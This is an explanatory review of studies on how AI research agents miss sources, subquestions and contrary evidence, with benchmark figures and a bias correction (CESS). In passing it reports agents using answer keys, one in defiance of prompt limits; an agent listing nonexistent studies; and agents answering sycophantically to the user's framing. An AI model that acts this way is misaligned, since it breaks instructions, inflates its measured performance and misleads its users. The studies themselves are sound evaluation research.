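|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge by paired score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 56% | 50% |
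| Yes/no judge, asked eight times about support and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% | 57% | 46% |
| Pipeline with the critical-fact rule | 24.6% | 2.7% | 90% | 44% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | 86% | 40% |

A flag from either repaired method is worth acting on, but the absence of a flag is not very reassuring, since at least 40% of the notes each method passes would still lack a fact. Both methods do better on omissions graded critical, catching 39.7% (pipeline) and 58.9% (single prompt) of them.

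The pipeline is also weak at finding invented content, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any listed fact. A developer would need a separate check for invented content.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the text

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a restatement of it elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A model that checks whether the note contains the fact finds the restatement and does not flag the omission.

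When the omitted fact still appears elsewhere in the note, a checker that does not flag the omission is arguably right. Without such pairs, the pipeline's detection rate would be 31% and the single prompt's 44%. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a clinician who reads only the examination section would not see the finding. They agree that this kind of omission loses the least information.

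Research reports have an equivalent that seems more serious. An agent might mention in its methods section that the largest trial found no effect, but leave this out of the summary. A fact-by-fact check of the whole report would miss the omission, though many readers would read only the summary. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would catch such cases, but they did not test this.

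### How far to trust the repair

Fox works at Composo, an AI evaluation company. He and his co-authors sell evaluation tools and recommend a pipeline they designed. They disclose this and have released the benchmark, the prompts and most of the judgements, so others can check the results.

A more technical objection is that the pipeline and the process that built the benchmark both list facts from the transcript, so the pipeline could be good at finding exactly the omissions its designers knew how to plant. Fox and colleagues answer that a crude fact-listing method with different prompts and a different extraction model scored 0.801 on the same pairs. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which system had given which verdict, and the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But that physician is one of the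 authors, and nobody outside the team has labelled the omissions.

The finding that ordinary judges miss omissions has more independent support than the repair does. Fox and colleagues cite DeLucia and colleagues (2026), who found that judges did little better than chance at assessing the completeness of medical chatbot answers, and Chen and colleagues (2026), who found a similar weakness outside medicine.

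The repair also worked less well on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission verified in an earlier audit. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes, but also 22.4% of the notes that the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with verified omissions and 44.2% of the cleared notes. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. After they reset its threshold on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the cleared notes. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named that omission about three-quarters of the time.

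For research agents, the bigger problem is where the list comes from. A clinical transcript contains everything that the note could omit, so a model can list it almost completely. A research agent works from the open web, which has no such boundary. In the invented case, a checker could list the findings in the 20 studies the agent opened and so catch a contrary result that the report left out, but the list would contain nothing from the other 40.

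Even for the opened studies, the check would be harder than in a clinic. Clinical notes leave out few important facts, so a missing one is informative. But 20 studies at 38 facts each yield 760 facts, and a good research report leaves out nearly all of them, so the checker must decide which missing facts are critical. Models are not naturally consistent about this. When Fox and colleagues asked two frontier models to grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.66 with written grading rules and a different pair of models. A checker of research reports would need comparable rules for each question, since a study's importance depends on what the user asked.

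### Whether people miss omissions too

People can find omissions in AI-written medical text. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. Neither the audits nor the comments show how many omissions people overlooked, because measuring that requires planted errors.

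In an experiment described by Fox and colleagues, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and had physicians review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. If omissions were harder for any reader to notice, the physicians should have caught a smaller share of them than of the objective errors. This suggests the large gap in the model experiments is partly a weakness of model judges.

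However, the physicians reviewed the messages without the source document, and a wrong dose is much harder to catch without the patient's record. The equal rates could therefore mean that the physicians were good at noticing gaps, or that the experiment made false statements unusually hard to catch. The physicians missed most errors of both kinds. In the published studies that Fox and colleagues collected, human reviewers caught between about 25% and 92% of the errors. The model methods caught 24.6% and 36.9%, near the bottom of that range, but the tasks varied too much for a direct comparison, and only some of the human reviewers had the source.

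Physicians also know what a message about a new medicine should mention, so they can check it against a mental list. Similarly, an expert reading a research report in their own field might notice at once that a famous trial is missing. Most people who ask an agent for a literature review lack that knowledge, so they would probably notice fewer missing studies than the physicians' results suggest.

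## Tests against known lists: how many sources and subquestions agents miss

To count the omissions agents make on their own, researchers need a reference list compiled without the agent's help. They give the agent the question and check how many of the listed items appear in its answer.

Some researchers give the agent the topic of a published survey or systematic review and compare its sources with the studies the review used. Others write questions whose complete answer is a fixed set, such as every country of one to two million people that meets certain health criteria in the World Bank's data for 2023. Tests based on reviews are closer to what people ask of research agents, but experts don't always agree on what belongs in a review. Questions with a fixed answer mostly avoid that disagreement, though answering them is more like looking up facts than reviewing a literature.

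### Agents against published reviews

Chatbots did very poorly in the oldest tests. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature up to January 2025 and found three studies that compared a chatbot's literature search with a human one. Recall ranged from 4% to 32%. Those studies came before OpenAI launched its deep research agent, so they are weak evidence of what agents miss now.

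*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (Bencze, Sokolowski et al., 2025) describes an early test of ChatGPT Deep Research, run on 6 May 2025. The researchers asked the agent to search PubMed, the main database of medical literature, for recent studies on AI in dental implantology. Their prompt gave the search terms and inclusion criteria, and told the agent to include paywalled articles. On the same day, two reviewers searched PubMed by hand with the same keywords, retrieved 124 records and judged 23 of them eligible. The agent said it had included 13 studies, but two of them did not exist. The other 11 were on the reviewers' list, so the agent's recall (sensitivity) was 11 out of 23, or 47.8%.

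Bencze and colleagues also report an accuracy of 88.7%, but a tool that rejected every record would have scored 81.5%, because 101 of the 124 records were irrelevant. Even the 47.8% recall may be too high. It implies that the agent missed 12 studies, but the paper's topic-by-topic account lists 17 missed articles, each with its own reference number. If all 17 were eligible, recall was 39%. The agent took 19 minutes, while the two reviewers spent 13 and 15 hours.

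*TaxoBench* uses 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. Each survey's list contains the papers its authors placed in their diagram of the field, 53 on average. In November and December 2025, seven commercial agents received the survey topics and had to find papers and sort them into categories. OpenAI's agent, built on o3, had the highest recall at 20.9%. Gemini reached 15.2% and Grok 12.8%, and the other four stayed below 7%.

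These figures are less certain than their decimal places imply. Over three runs, o3 averaged 17.8%. The prompts also differed. Three of the weakest agents had prompts that limited them to papers with a version on the preprint server arXiv, and Gemini's prompt gave the topic of every survey as "LLM alignment" because of a template error. Comparisons among the seven agents are therefore not very reliable, although o3, Grok and Perplexity shared a prompt.

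The *TaxoBench* team later repeated the test with three newer models. The table sets their results beside those of o3.

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (late 2025) | 35.4 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 171.0 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |

o3 listed 35 papers, while the experts' lists averaged 53, so its recall could have reached only about two thirds even if every paper had been correct. The newer agents listed more papers than the experts did and still missed about three quarters of the experts' papers, so list length can't explain their omissions. However, the retest was harder because the newer agents received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title, and failed runs counted as zero, so the small gain is weak evidence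 that agents have stagnated.

### How much a library login changes

The most recent test, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), is also the most informative about causes. It used a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The reviewers had searched for every peer-reviewed article containing that exact phrase and found 102, published between 1968 and 2023. In late July and early August 2026, the researchers gave five AI tools the same task.

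Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the 102. ChatGPT's deep research mode found 40, Gemini's 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15, and Claude's web interface 7. Together, the five found 57. According to Gemini's report, 35 articles passed its screening, but the report listed only 16, so nobody could check the rest.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran the two coding agents again with an identical prompt, once without a login and once signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. Signing in raised Codex's count from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Most of the additional articles came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform. The share of articles out of reach was probably larger than the one third in the invented case.

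Articles were also hard to find for reasons other than paywalls. American Meteorological Society journals are free to read after a year, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there without a login. The site did not block Codex, which found eight. Wiley stores older articles from the journal *Weather* as scanned images, so a search can't match words in their text. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

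The login got the agents past some of these automated blocks as well as the paywalls, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also covered only one topic and ran each tool once. But it shows that researchers can mistake a lack of access for a weakness in the agent. The same may be true of other tests in which agents searched the open web, since people who use these agents often have subscriptions that the tested agents lacked.

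Access doesn't fully explain which articles the agents missed. After the login, Codex found 72% of the articles published before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onward. Claude Code, with the same subscriptions, found 39% and 93%. A review based on Claude Code's search would make the literature seem to begin much later than it did.

In 84 of the 102 articles, the phrase appears only in passing, and an author could leave most of those out of a review without harm. Each of the five tools found between 4 and 12 of the other 18, which discuss the subject properly. That is a better rate than their overall recall of 7% to 41%, but even the best tool missed a third of these 18. All five missed a 1998 study of storm systems over the United Kingdom, one of the four articles that the reviewers considered essential.

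AI tools can omit articles even when they are given all of them. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full set of 102 PDFs and asked for a critical synthesis. Claude Code cited 79 articles, including all 18 important ones. Google's NotebookLM cited 41 and missed two of the 18. Codex cited 27 and missed five, four of them published in 2020 or later. Codex's search without a login had found newer articles more easily than older ones, so a user who knew only about that bias would have looked for the missing articles among the older ones.

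### When the agent finds the answer key

If a test is built on a published review, an agent can find that review online, copy its reference list, and appear to have done the search.

Al Kalbani and colleagues found that NotebookLM's search drew on the benchmark's public dataset even though the prompt forbade it, and they left that search out of the scores. The *TaxoBench* team inspected all 504 runs of the seven original agents and found that in 119 of them the agent had retrieved the survey on which its test was based. A survey isn't on its own reference list, so retrieving it doesn't directly raise recall, but the agent could have taken papers from it.

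Copying probably did not account for the ranking. Qwen retrieved the surveys 77 of the 119 times and had a recall of only 4.4%, while o3 retrieved them four times. But copying raises recall where it happens, so leakage makes agents look better at searching than they are.

Telling an agent not to look for the survey is a weak safeguard, as NotebookLM's search showed. The neutral topic descriptions in the *TaxoBench* retest are better because they leave out the survey's title, though a good search on the topic may still find it. Researchers can also have the agent search a frozen collection of documents with the survey removed, but this doesn't test the agent on the live web, where most people use research agents.

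The Spanish plume review appeared more than a year before the tests, and Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen it in training. If so, the models could recall it even though it was removed from the search results.

### Are the experts' lists right?

All these recall figures assume that the agent should have found every paper on the experts' list. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested that assumption on 250 computer science papers from June 2025, using each paper's bibliography as the list.

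One search pipeline reads a whole paper, writes keyword queries, collects candidates from three scholarly databases, and then follows the references of the papers it finds. It passed 80% recall with 10,000 candidates, while plain keyword search levelled off at about 15% even with 100,000.

The bibliographies average 37 papers, so 80% recall in a pool of 10,000 candidates means about 30 wanted papers, a precision of roughly 0.3%. Ten thousand candidates are too many to read, so the pipeline also has to rank them. With the best ranking method, recall was 9.6% in the top 20, 22.2% in the top 100 and 51.9% in the top 1,000. The top-100 figure is close to what current agents achieved in the *TaxoBench* retest, although the tasks differ. Following references can get most of the wanted papers into the candidate pool, but the agent must still recognise them.

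Sahu and colleagues then tested whether the human bibliographies were a good standard. A model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each cited paper's title and abstract with the full text of the paper citing it and graded its relevance from 0 to 5. Only 51.4% of the human citations scored at least 3, which they count as moderately relevant. For lists of the same length from the two best ranking methods, the shares were 86.0% and 87.8%.

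Some of the human citations had little to do with the topic, such as those to software and to the standard papers behind widely used methods. If an agent leaves a paper on a common optimisation algorithm out of a survey on an unrelated topic, the reader loses nothing. People also cite their own and their co-authors' papers about two and a half times as often as the best ranking methods select such papers, but these citations make up only 5.1% of the human lists and can explain little of the gap.

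The 51.4% depends heavily on the relevance cutoff. Another 38.2% of the human citations scored 2, one grade below it. If a 2 counted as relevant, about 90% of the human citations would pass, against 98% or more for the two best ranking methods, and the gap would shrink from about 35 percentage points to between 8 and 10.

The comparison also favours the ranking methods, because they choose papers by comparing the full text with titles and abstracts, and the judge grades their choices on the same material. A paper that matters for something in its appendix looks irrelevant to both. Sahu and colleagues note that they have not checked the judge against human ratings, and that the benchmark covers only computer science. The result is good evidence that bibliographies contain many marginal papers, but much weaker evidence that half of each bibliography is irrelevant.

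Recall would stay low even if only about half of the papers on the *TaxoBench* lists mattered. If the share were 51.4%, and every listed paper an agent found was among those that mattered, recall would rise from 20.9% to 41% for o3 and from 25.1% to 49% for Qwen3.8 Max. Both would still miss more than half. The true correction is probably smaller, because the lists contain only papers that experts placed in a diagram of the field, which should exclude most software credits and courtesy citations.

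Expert lists can also leave out relevant papers. An agent's precision score falls when it finds one of these papers. A paper that both the agent and the experts miss isn't counted as an omission, which makes the agent's recall look higher than it is. Recall against an expert list measures how much of the experts' selection an agent found. Estimating how much of the whole literature it found requires other methods, such as comparing two independent searches.

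### Stopping too early and padding the list

Questions with a fixed answer set avoid much of this argument. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 such questions across 17 fields, most of them tied to a named source and year. Three reviewers answered each question without seeing the official answer, and the team corrected or dropped questions on which the reviewers disagreed.

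An agent answering one of these questions has to decide whether it has stopped finding new items because none are left or because it has been looking in the wrong places. If it stops too soon, it misses the obscure items, but if it tries too hard to avoid omissions, it adds doubtful candidates.

Gupta and colleagues report the share of questions on which an agent's list was exactly right, had no correct items, or was complete but included wrong items. Subtracting these shares from 100% gives the share of lists that were partly correct but incomplete, some of which also included wrong items.

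| System | Exactly right | Incomplete | Complete, with wrong items added | Nothing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 22.9% | 5.9% | 45.3% |

The two best systems returned an incomplete list about one time in eight and a list padded with wrong items about one time in ten. A reader can check the items and strike out the wrong ones, but can't tell from the list what is missing.

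Google researchers built this benchmark, a Google model came first on it, and another Google model judged whether answers matched. Google also owns Kaggle, which ran the evaluation. Matching names against a fixed list leaves little room for favouritism, but an independent replication would still be useful. All the systems in the table date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

An agent seems able to find much of what it misses on these questions. When Gupta and colleagues let the Gemini agent make eight attempts at each question, the share of exactly right lists rose from 67.2% to 85.7%, though most people ask only once.

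An agent can list too few studies or too many, so a score that measures only one of these errors is easy to game. The report in the invented case has a precision of 100% even though it misses 45 of the 60 relevant studies, which gives it a recall of 25%. Another agent could reach a recall of 100% by listing 600 studies that include all 60 relevant ones, but its precision would be 10%.

F1 is calculated from precision (P) and recall (R) as

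F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

The short list scores 40% and the padded one 18%. A third agent that listed 60 studies, 40 of them relevant, would score 67%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would overrate padded lists. An agent that listed every paper ever published would average about 50%, because its recall would be perfect. Its F1 would be close to zero, because F1 is at most twice the lower of precision and recall.

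F1 counts a missing study and an irrelevant one as about equally bad, but readers seldom do. By F1, o3 beat all three newer models in the *TaxoBench* retest, even though GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 Max found more of the experts' papers. A reader who is worried about omissions and willing to discard irrelevant papers would prefer Qwen3.8 Max's list of 171 papers to o3's list of 35. Researchers should report recall and precision next to F1 so that readers can choose.

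### Answers that depend on every document

*Total Recall QA* (Rafiee, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2026) exposes omissions through questions with a single number as the answer, rather than by asking the agent for a list. To calculate the number, the agent must combine information from all the relevant documents. If a question asks for the average of some figure over every US state with more than five million people, an agent that misses a few states will usually get the wrong average.

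They generated most of the questions from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, so they knew which articles each answer required. The average number of relevant items per question ranged from 9 to 22 across their three question sets. The three agents they tested were research designs running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small and old model. On the two Wikipedia sets, all the searches in a run together retrieved between 2.3% and 3.4% of the relevant items.

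We can infer almost nothing about current commercial agents from those percentages. The tested agents made about the same number of searches however many documents a question required, and when they did search more, they mostly retrieved irrelevant material. An agent that searches this way will miss the most sources on questions with the largest literatures. It would be worth testing whether stronger agents adjust their effort to the size of the task, because users with broad questions need them to.

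An agent can give a correct number without having found everything. If a question asks for a maximum, the agent only has to read the document with the largest value. Models can also remember the answer. Without search, GPT-5.2 got 30.2% of one Wikipedia set exactly right, the same share as when it received 50 retrieved documents. Rafiee and colleagues therefore also generated a catalogue of 476,842 fictional products, which no model could have learned about in training. On questions about these products, GPT-5.2 without search got 1.7% exactly right.

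A wrong number doesn't prove an omission either. When GPT-5.2 received every relevant document and nothing else, it still gave exact answers to only 56.8%, 27.1% and 5.6% of the questions in the three sets. Most of its errors came from combining the information wrongly. To find out what an agent missed, researchers have to look at the documents it retrieved.

### Skipped subquestions

Researchers can score subquestions in the same way, by listing the parts of a request and checking which ones the report answers. The score depends greatly on what counts as an answer. In the dental test, Bencze and colleagues asked about eight topics, and the agent wrote something on all eight, so a scorer who only looked for a passage on each topic would give it full marks.

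The missing studies were nevertheless concentrated in a few topics. The paper lists seven missed articles on recognising implants in X-rays, five on predicting whether an implant will fuse with the bone, four on computer-guided placement, one on implant design and none on the other topics. The agent reported finding no studies on surface treatments, and the manual search found none either, but a reader could not have told from the agent's report alone whether this was a real gap in the literature or a failed search.

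The Spanish plume test shows the same difference between touching on a subquestion and answering it. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for a synthesis under ten headings, one of them on the geographical origin of the air, and all three tools wrote something under each. But according to one of the two expert reviewers, who was also lead author of the original review, none of the tools recognised that Spain lies on the air's path from Africa, which is central to the debate about its origin. To reveal that omission, a checklist would have to include the points an expert expects under each heading, not just the headings.

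Both prompts spelled out their parts, which makes skipping one less likely. Agents have more trouble when they must work out the parts themselves. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max covered less than half of the hidden checklists. *TaxoBench* examined 1,000 model-generated taxonomies and judged that 77.5% lacked a core branch of the topic and 58.0% lacked a subfield.

The 77.5% partly reflects how one group of experts chose to divide a field. Two people with a background in the subject sorted the papers of ten surveys without seeing the experts' version, and their groupings agreed with each other less than the models' groupings agreed with the experts'. A model can also cover a subject under a heading that no expert used. But the two people came much closer than the models to the experts' overall tree structure, so some of the missing branches are probably real omissions.

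Skipping a subquestion can add wrong items to an answer instead of leaving a gap. One of Gupta and colleagues' questions asks which botanists with papers in a certain library collection never held a particular professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the right collection and listed the botanists, but did not remove those who had held the post, so its list would look more thorough to a reader than the correct one.

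On another question, about the punctuality of American airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain the data, told the user it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues score only the final list, so GPT-5 Pro got the same score for admitting the problem as it would have for listing only wrong airports. Guessing would not have lowered its score and might have got some airports right.

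## Unmentioned counterevidence: audits of reports and experiments on search order

A reference list shows how many studies an agent missed, but not whether they would have changed the report's conclusion. Omissions do the most damage when the missing studies all contradict that conclusion, and the way an agent searches can cause this.

### How a search becomes lopsided

Suppose 20 studies test whether remote work raises productivity, and ten support the claim while ten contradict it. The agent's first search ranks a supportive study of call centres at the top. That study measures output per hour, so the agent next searches for "remote work output per hour" and mostly gets similar studies. It opens six in all, five of them supportive, and stops because it judges the evidence consistent. It then reports that most studies find a gain, cites all six accurately and mentions the exception.

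Every citation in that report would pass a check, but the report cites five supportive studies and one opposing study from a literature that is evenly split. An agent that opened six of the 20 studies at random would get five or more supportive ones only about 7% of the time. A reader who assumes the six are a random sample therefore has good reason to believe the claim. But the agent's first find influenced what it looked for next, so the majority is partly due to how one search happened to rank the studies.

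### Accurate citations that conflict with the wider evidence

Checking for omitted counterevidence requires looking beyond the report's own sources. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as supported only if a source backs every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts it. Its list of errors in agent reports includes omitted counterevidence, for example when a report cites one trial and ignores a larger meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that contradicts it.

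One of their cases comes from SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims. SciFact labels as true the claim that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the abstract it provides supports this. The team's checking agent rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. The newer studies cover a broader range of conditions, so both results may be right, but a patient would want to know both.

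The team sampled claims from 15 agent reports and found that 27.0% were unsupported by this standard, not counting errors it had planted. This figure also includes invented sources and wrong numbers, and the team deliberately oversampled claims that were important or likely to be wrong, so it is not a rate of omitted counterevidence. The reports came from OpenAI's agent on o3, Gemini on 2.5 Pro and an open-source agent. Newer systems have since replaced all three.

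PhD-level specialists were poor at this kind of checking when they worked alone, even on reports in their own fields. They correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 claims with known answers that the team had hidden among the others. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successive checking agents. The planted errors were things like swapped citations and altered numbers, so these figures don't measure how often specialists would notice missing counterevidence.

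The team's checking agent, running on GPT-4.1, matched the final expert labels on 83.4% of claims and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking the 30 claims in the invented report would cost about $35.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

When a question has two well-known sides, a checker can see that something is missing from a report without finding the missing studies. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 168 questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on contested issues. The questions take a side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

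The researchers split each answer into statements, and a model judge labelled each one as agreeing with the question's premise, disagreeing with it or neutral. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. The results date from 27 August 2025. The last column is a rough estimate that multiplies the average number of statements by the share that addressed the question, across all 303 questions in the audit.

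| System | One-sided answers | Statements per answer that address the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 124 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 24 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 7 |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 69.7% | 14 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 5 |

The systems that make the fewest relevant statements have the highest rates of one-sided answers, which the scoring rule may partly explain. If four out of five statements favoured the question's side, whichever system wrote them, an answer with three statements would be one-sided about half the time, and an answer with 24 less than 1% of the time. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Copilot is more biased than GPT-5.

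The GPT-5 figure is harder to explain away. More than half of its reports contained no contrary statements, although they had far more room for them than any other system's reports and needed only one to pass. The rule is lenient towards long reports, since it counts a report as balanced even if it has one sentence of objection among a hundred in favour.

Another weakness of the audit is that it counts an answer containing only neutral statements as one-sided. The researchers compared the model judge with human raters on confidence and factual support, but report no such comparison for the labels that determine whether an answer is one-sided. They also did not assess whether the answers were correct.

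Because the audit covers only finished answers and their sources, it can't show why the contrary material is missing. The agent may have missed it while searching, dropped it while writing, or treated the question as a request for one side. A user who asks why bottled water should be banned has literally asked only for reasons to ban it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the system goes along with the user's apparent view. Running neutral versions of the same questions would have helped separate the effect of the wording from that of the search.

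One pair of answers suggests that the wording of a question affects which evidence an agent reports. GPT-5 deep research mostly argued for a ban when asked why bottled water should be banned, and against one when asked why it should not. The second answer cited a university where the number of plastic bottles thrown away rose by 8.5% after a ban because students bought other drinks instead. Someone considering a ban needs that finding at least as much as someone opposing one. The agent could evidently find contrary evidence when the question called for it, so asking a question both ways is an easy precaution, though one example can't show how reliably it works.

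### Reversing the order of the documents

Researchers can test whether the search itself biases the evidence an agent reads by changing the order of the documents while keeping the documents the same. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using a fixed pool of candidate documents that the agent could open for each question. Each document has a score from −1 to +1 showing which way its evidence points. In the remote work example, the pool averages 0, while the six studies the agent opened average 0.67.

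They tested Open Deep Research, a public agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, on 36 debatable claims. They replaced its search tool with one that drew only on the pool and left its planning and writing unchanged. The agent searched each pool with supporting documents ranked first and again with opposing documents ranked first. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 216 runs with four searches each.

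The two runs in each pair started with the same query and used the same random numbers. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs and the sequences of opened documents differed in 75.0%. This is direct evidence that what an agent reads early changes what it looks for later.

After two documents, the average score of the documents the agent had read differed by 0.585 between the two orderings, equivalent to about 29 percentage points in the share of supporting documents. Reading more doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In a separate test on 36 claims, with a different search set-up and up to ten rounds, the difference was 0.957.

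Real search engines do not sort results by which side they support, so these figures measure how closely an agent can follow a biased ranking, not how biased ordinary rankings are. The effect was also smaller in medicine, where the gap between the orderings was 0.245 on 200 questions from systematic reviews and about 0.04 on another 200 such questions.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether agents bias the evidence by choosing when to stop searching. On the medical questions, they compared documents chosen by the agent with documents chosen at random, and searches the agent could end with searches fixed at ten rounds. Across 4,800 runs, agents that could decide when to stop did so after about five rounds on average.

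For a given question, the agent's choice of documents shifted the evidence fairly consistently across runs (intraclass correlation 0.68, where 1 means that runs agree perfectly). The effect of stopping was barely repeatable, at 0.10. So there is better evidence that agents choose documents selectively than that they stop at a convenient moment.

### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

If an auditor knows how likely the agent was to open each document, the auditor can estimate what the whole pool would have shown. Opinion pollsters do something similar when they give more weight to people who rarely answer surveys. Xiao and colleagues call their version Causal Evidence Selection Correction, or CESS. It starts from this estimate:

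raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

The sum Σ runs over the rounds that the agent completed, and the terms are:

- **m̄** is the average predicted score of all documents in the pool, from a model that makes its predictions before the search starts.
- **K** is the maximum number of rounds.
- **Y** is the actual score of the document opened in a round, and **m** is its predicted score.
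- **N** is the number of documents in the pool.
- **p** is the probability that the agent would choose that document in that round.
- **s** is the probability that the search would still be running in that round. It is 1 if the number of rounds is fixed.

Dividing by p gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open, and dividing by s makes up for rounds cut off by early stopping. If the probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of being opened, the raw estimate averaged over many runs equals the true pool average, even if the predictions are poor.

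In the remote work example, suppose the agent opens six documents and the model predicts 0 for every study. Suppose also that each supporting study has an 8% chance of being chosen in any round, and each opposing study has a 2% chance. A supporting study then adds 1 / (20 × 0.08) = 0.625 to the sum, and an opposing one adds −1 / (20 × 0.02) = −2.5. With five supporting studies and one opposing, the sum is 0.625, and dividing by six gives about 0.10. This is far closer to the true average of 0 than the uncorrected 0.67.

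But the result depends heavily on a few documents. If the agent had happened to open two opposing studies, the estimate would have been −0.42, and with none it would have been 0.63. CESS therefore moves the raw estimate part of the way back towards the prediction:

CESS = m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄)

The researchers then limited the result to the range from −1 to +1. With λ = 0.5, the three estimates in the example shrink to −0.21, 0.05 and 0.31. They set λ at about 0.55 for the medical questions and at 0.5 for the public agent. For the public agent, they also limited the raw estimate to the same range before shrinking it.

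### Whether the correction helps

The table gives the average error against the true pool average and how far each estimate shifted when the document order was reversed. The medical results are averages over two query-writing models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searching for four rounds.

| Estimate | Medical questions: error | Shift | Public agent, first two documents: error | Shift | Up to ten rounds: error | Shift |
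|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 | 0.411 | 0.957 |
| Prediction only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.420 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.161 |

Compared with the average of the documents read, CESS cut the error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% for the public agent. The prediction, which ignores everything the agent read, accounts on its own for about 97% of the second reduction. Even after correction, the estimate put the pool in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) 31% of the time, down from 49%.

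In the ten-round test, a much simpler method had a lower error than CESS, at 0.243. It moved the average of the documents read three quarters of the way towards the typical answer on a separate set of questions. CESS was less sensitive to the order of the documents, at 0.161 against 0.239 for the simpler method. In 28 comparisons with a shrinkage method at equal error, CESS was clearly less sensitive to order in 10 and no different in 18. At equal sensitivity, CESS had the lower error in 3 comparisons and the higher error in 10. The medical questions and the order experiments are good evidence that the problem is real, but the evidence that CESS is the best remedy is mixed.

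An auditor also can't use the correction to show that a search was harmless. Two runs with opposite rankings should give nearly the same corrected estimate, because the correction removes the difference, even though the agent read different documents and probably wrote different reports. Measuring the effect of a search method requires comparing the uncorrected averages from runs that differ only in that method.

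The correction depends on information that users of commercial agents don't have. The auditor must know every document in the pool and the probability of opening each one, and knowing the whole pool is impossible on the open web. Xiao and colleagues had the probabilities only because their own software chose documents at random and recorded them. The correction also needs a score for each document's direction, which they took from existing datasets. For the medical studies, the score records whether an outcome rose or fell, not how large or beneficial the change was.

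Another limit is that both models are small by 2026 standards, and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. A stronger agent might look for contrary evidence without being asked, or it might follow the ranking just as closely.

### When part of the pool is out of reach

If the agent could never have opened some documents, no weighting can recover what they contain. Xiao and colleagues then give a range instead of a single estimate. If ρ is the share of the pool that is out of reach and A is the average score of the rest, the pool average must lie between

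(1 − ρ) × A − ρ and (1 − ρ) × A + ρ.

The lower end assumes that every unreachable document opposes the claim, and the upper end assumes that they all support it.

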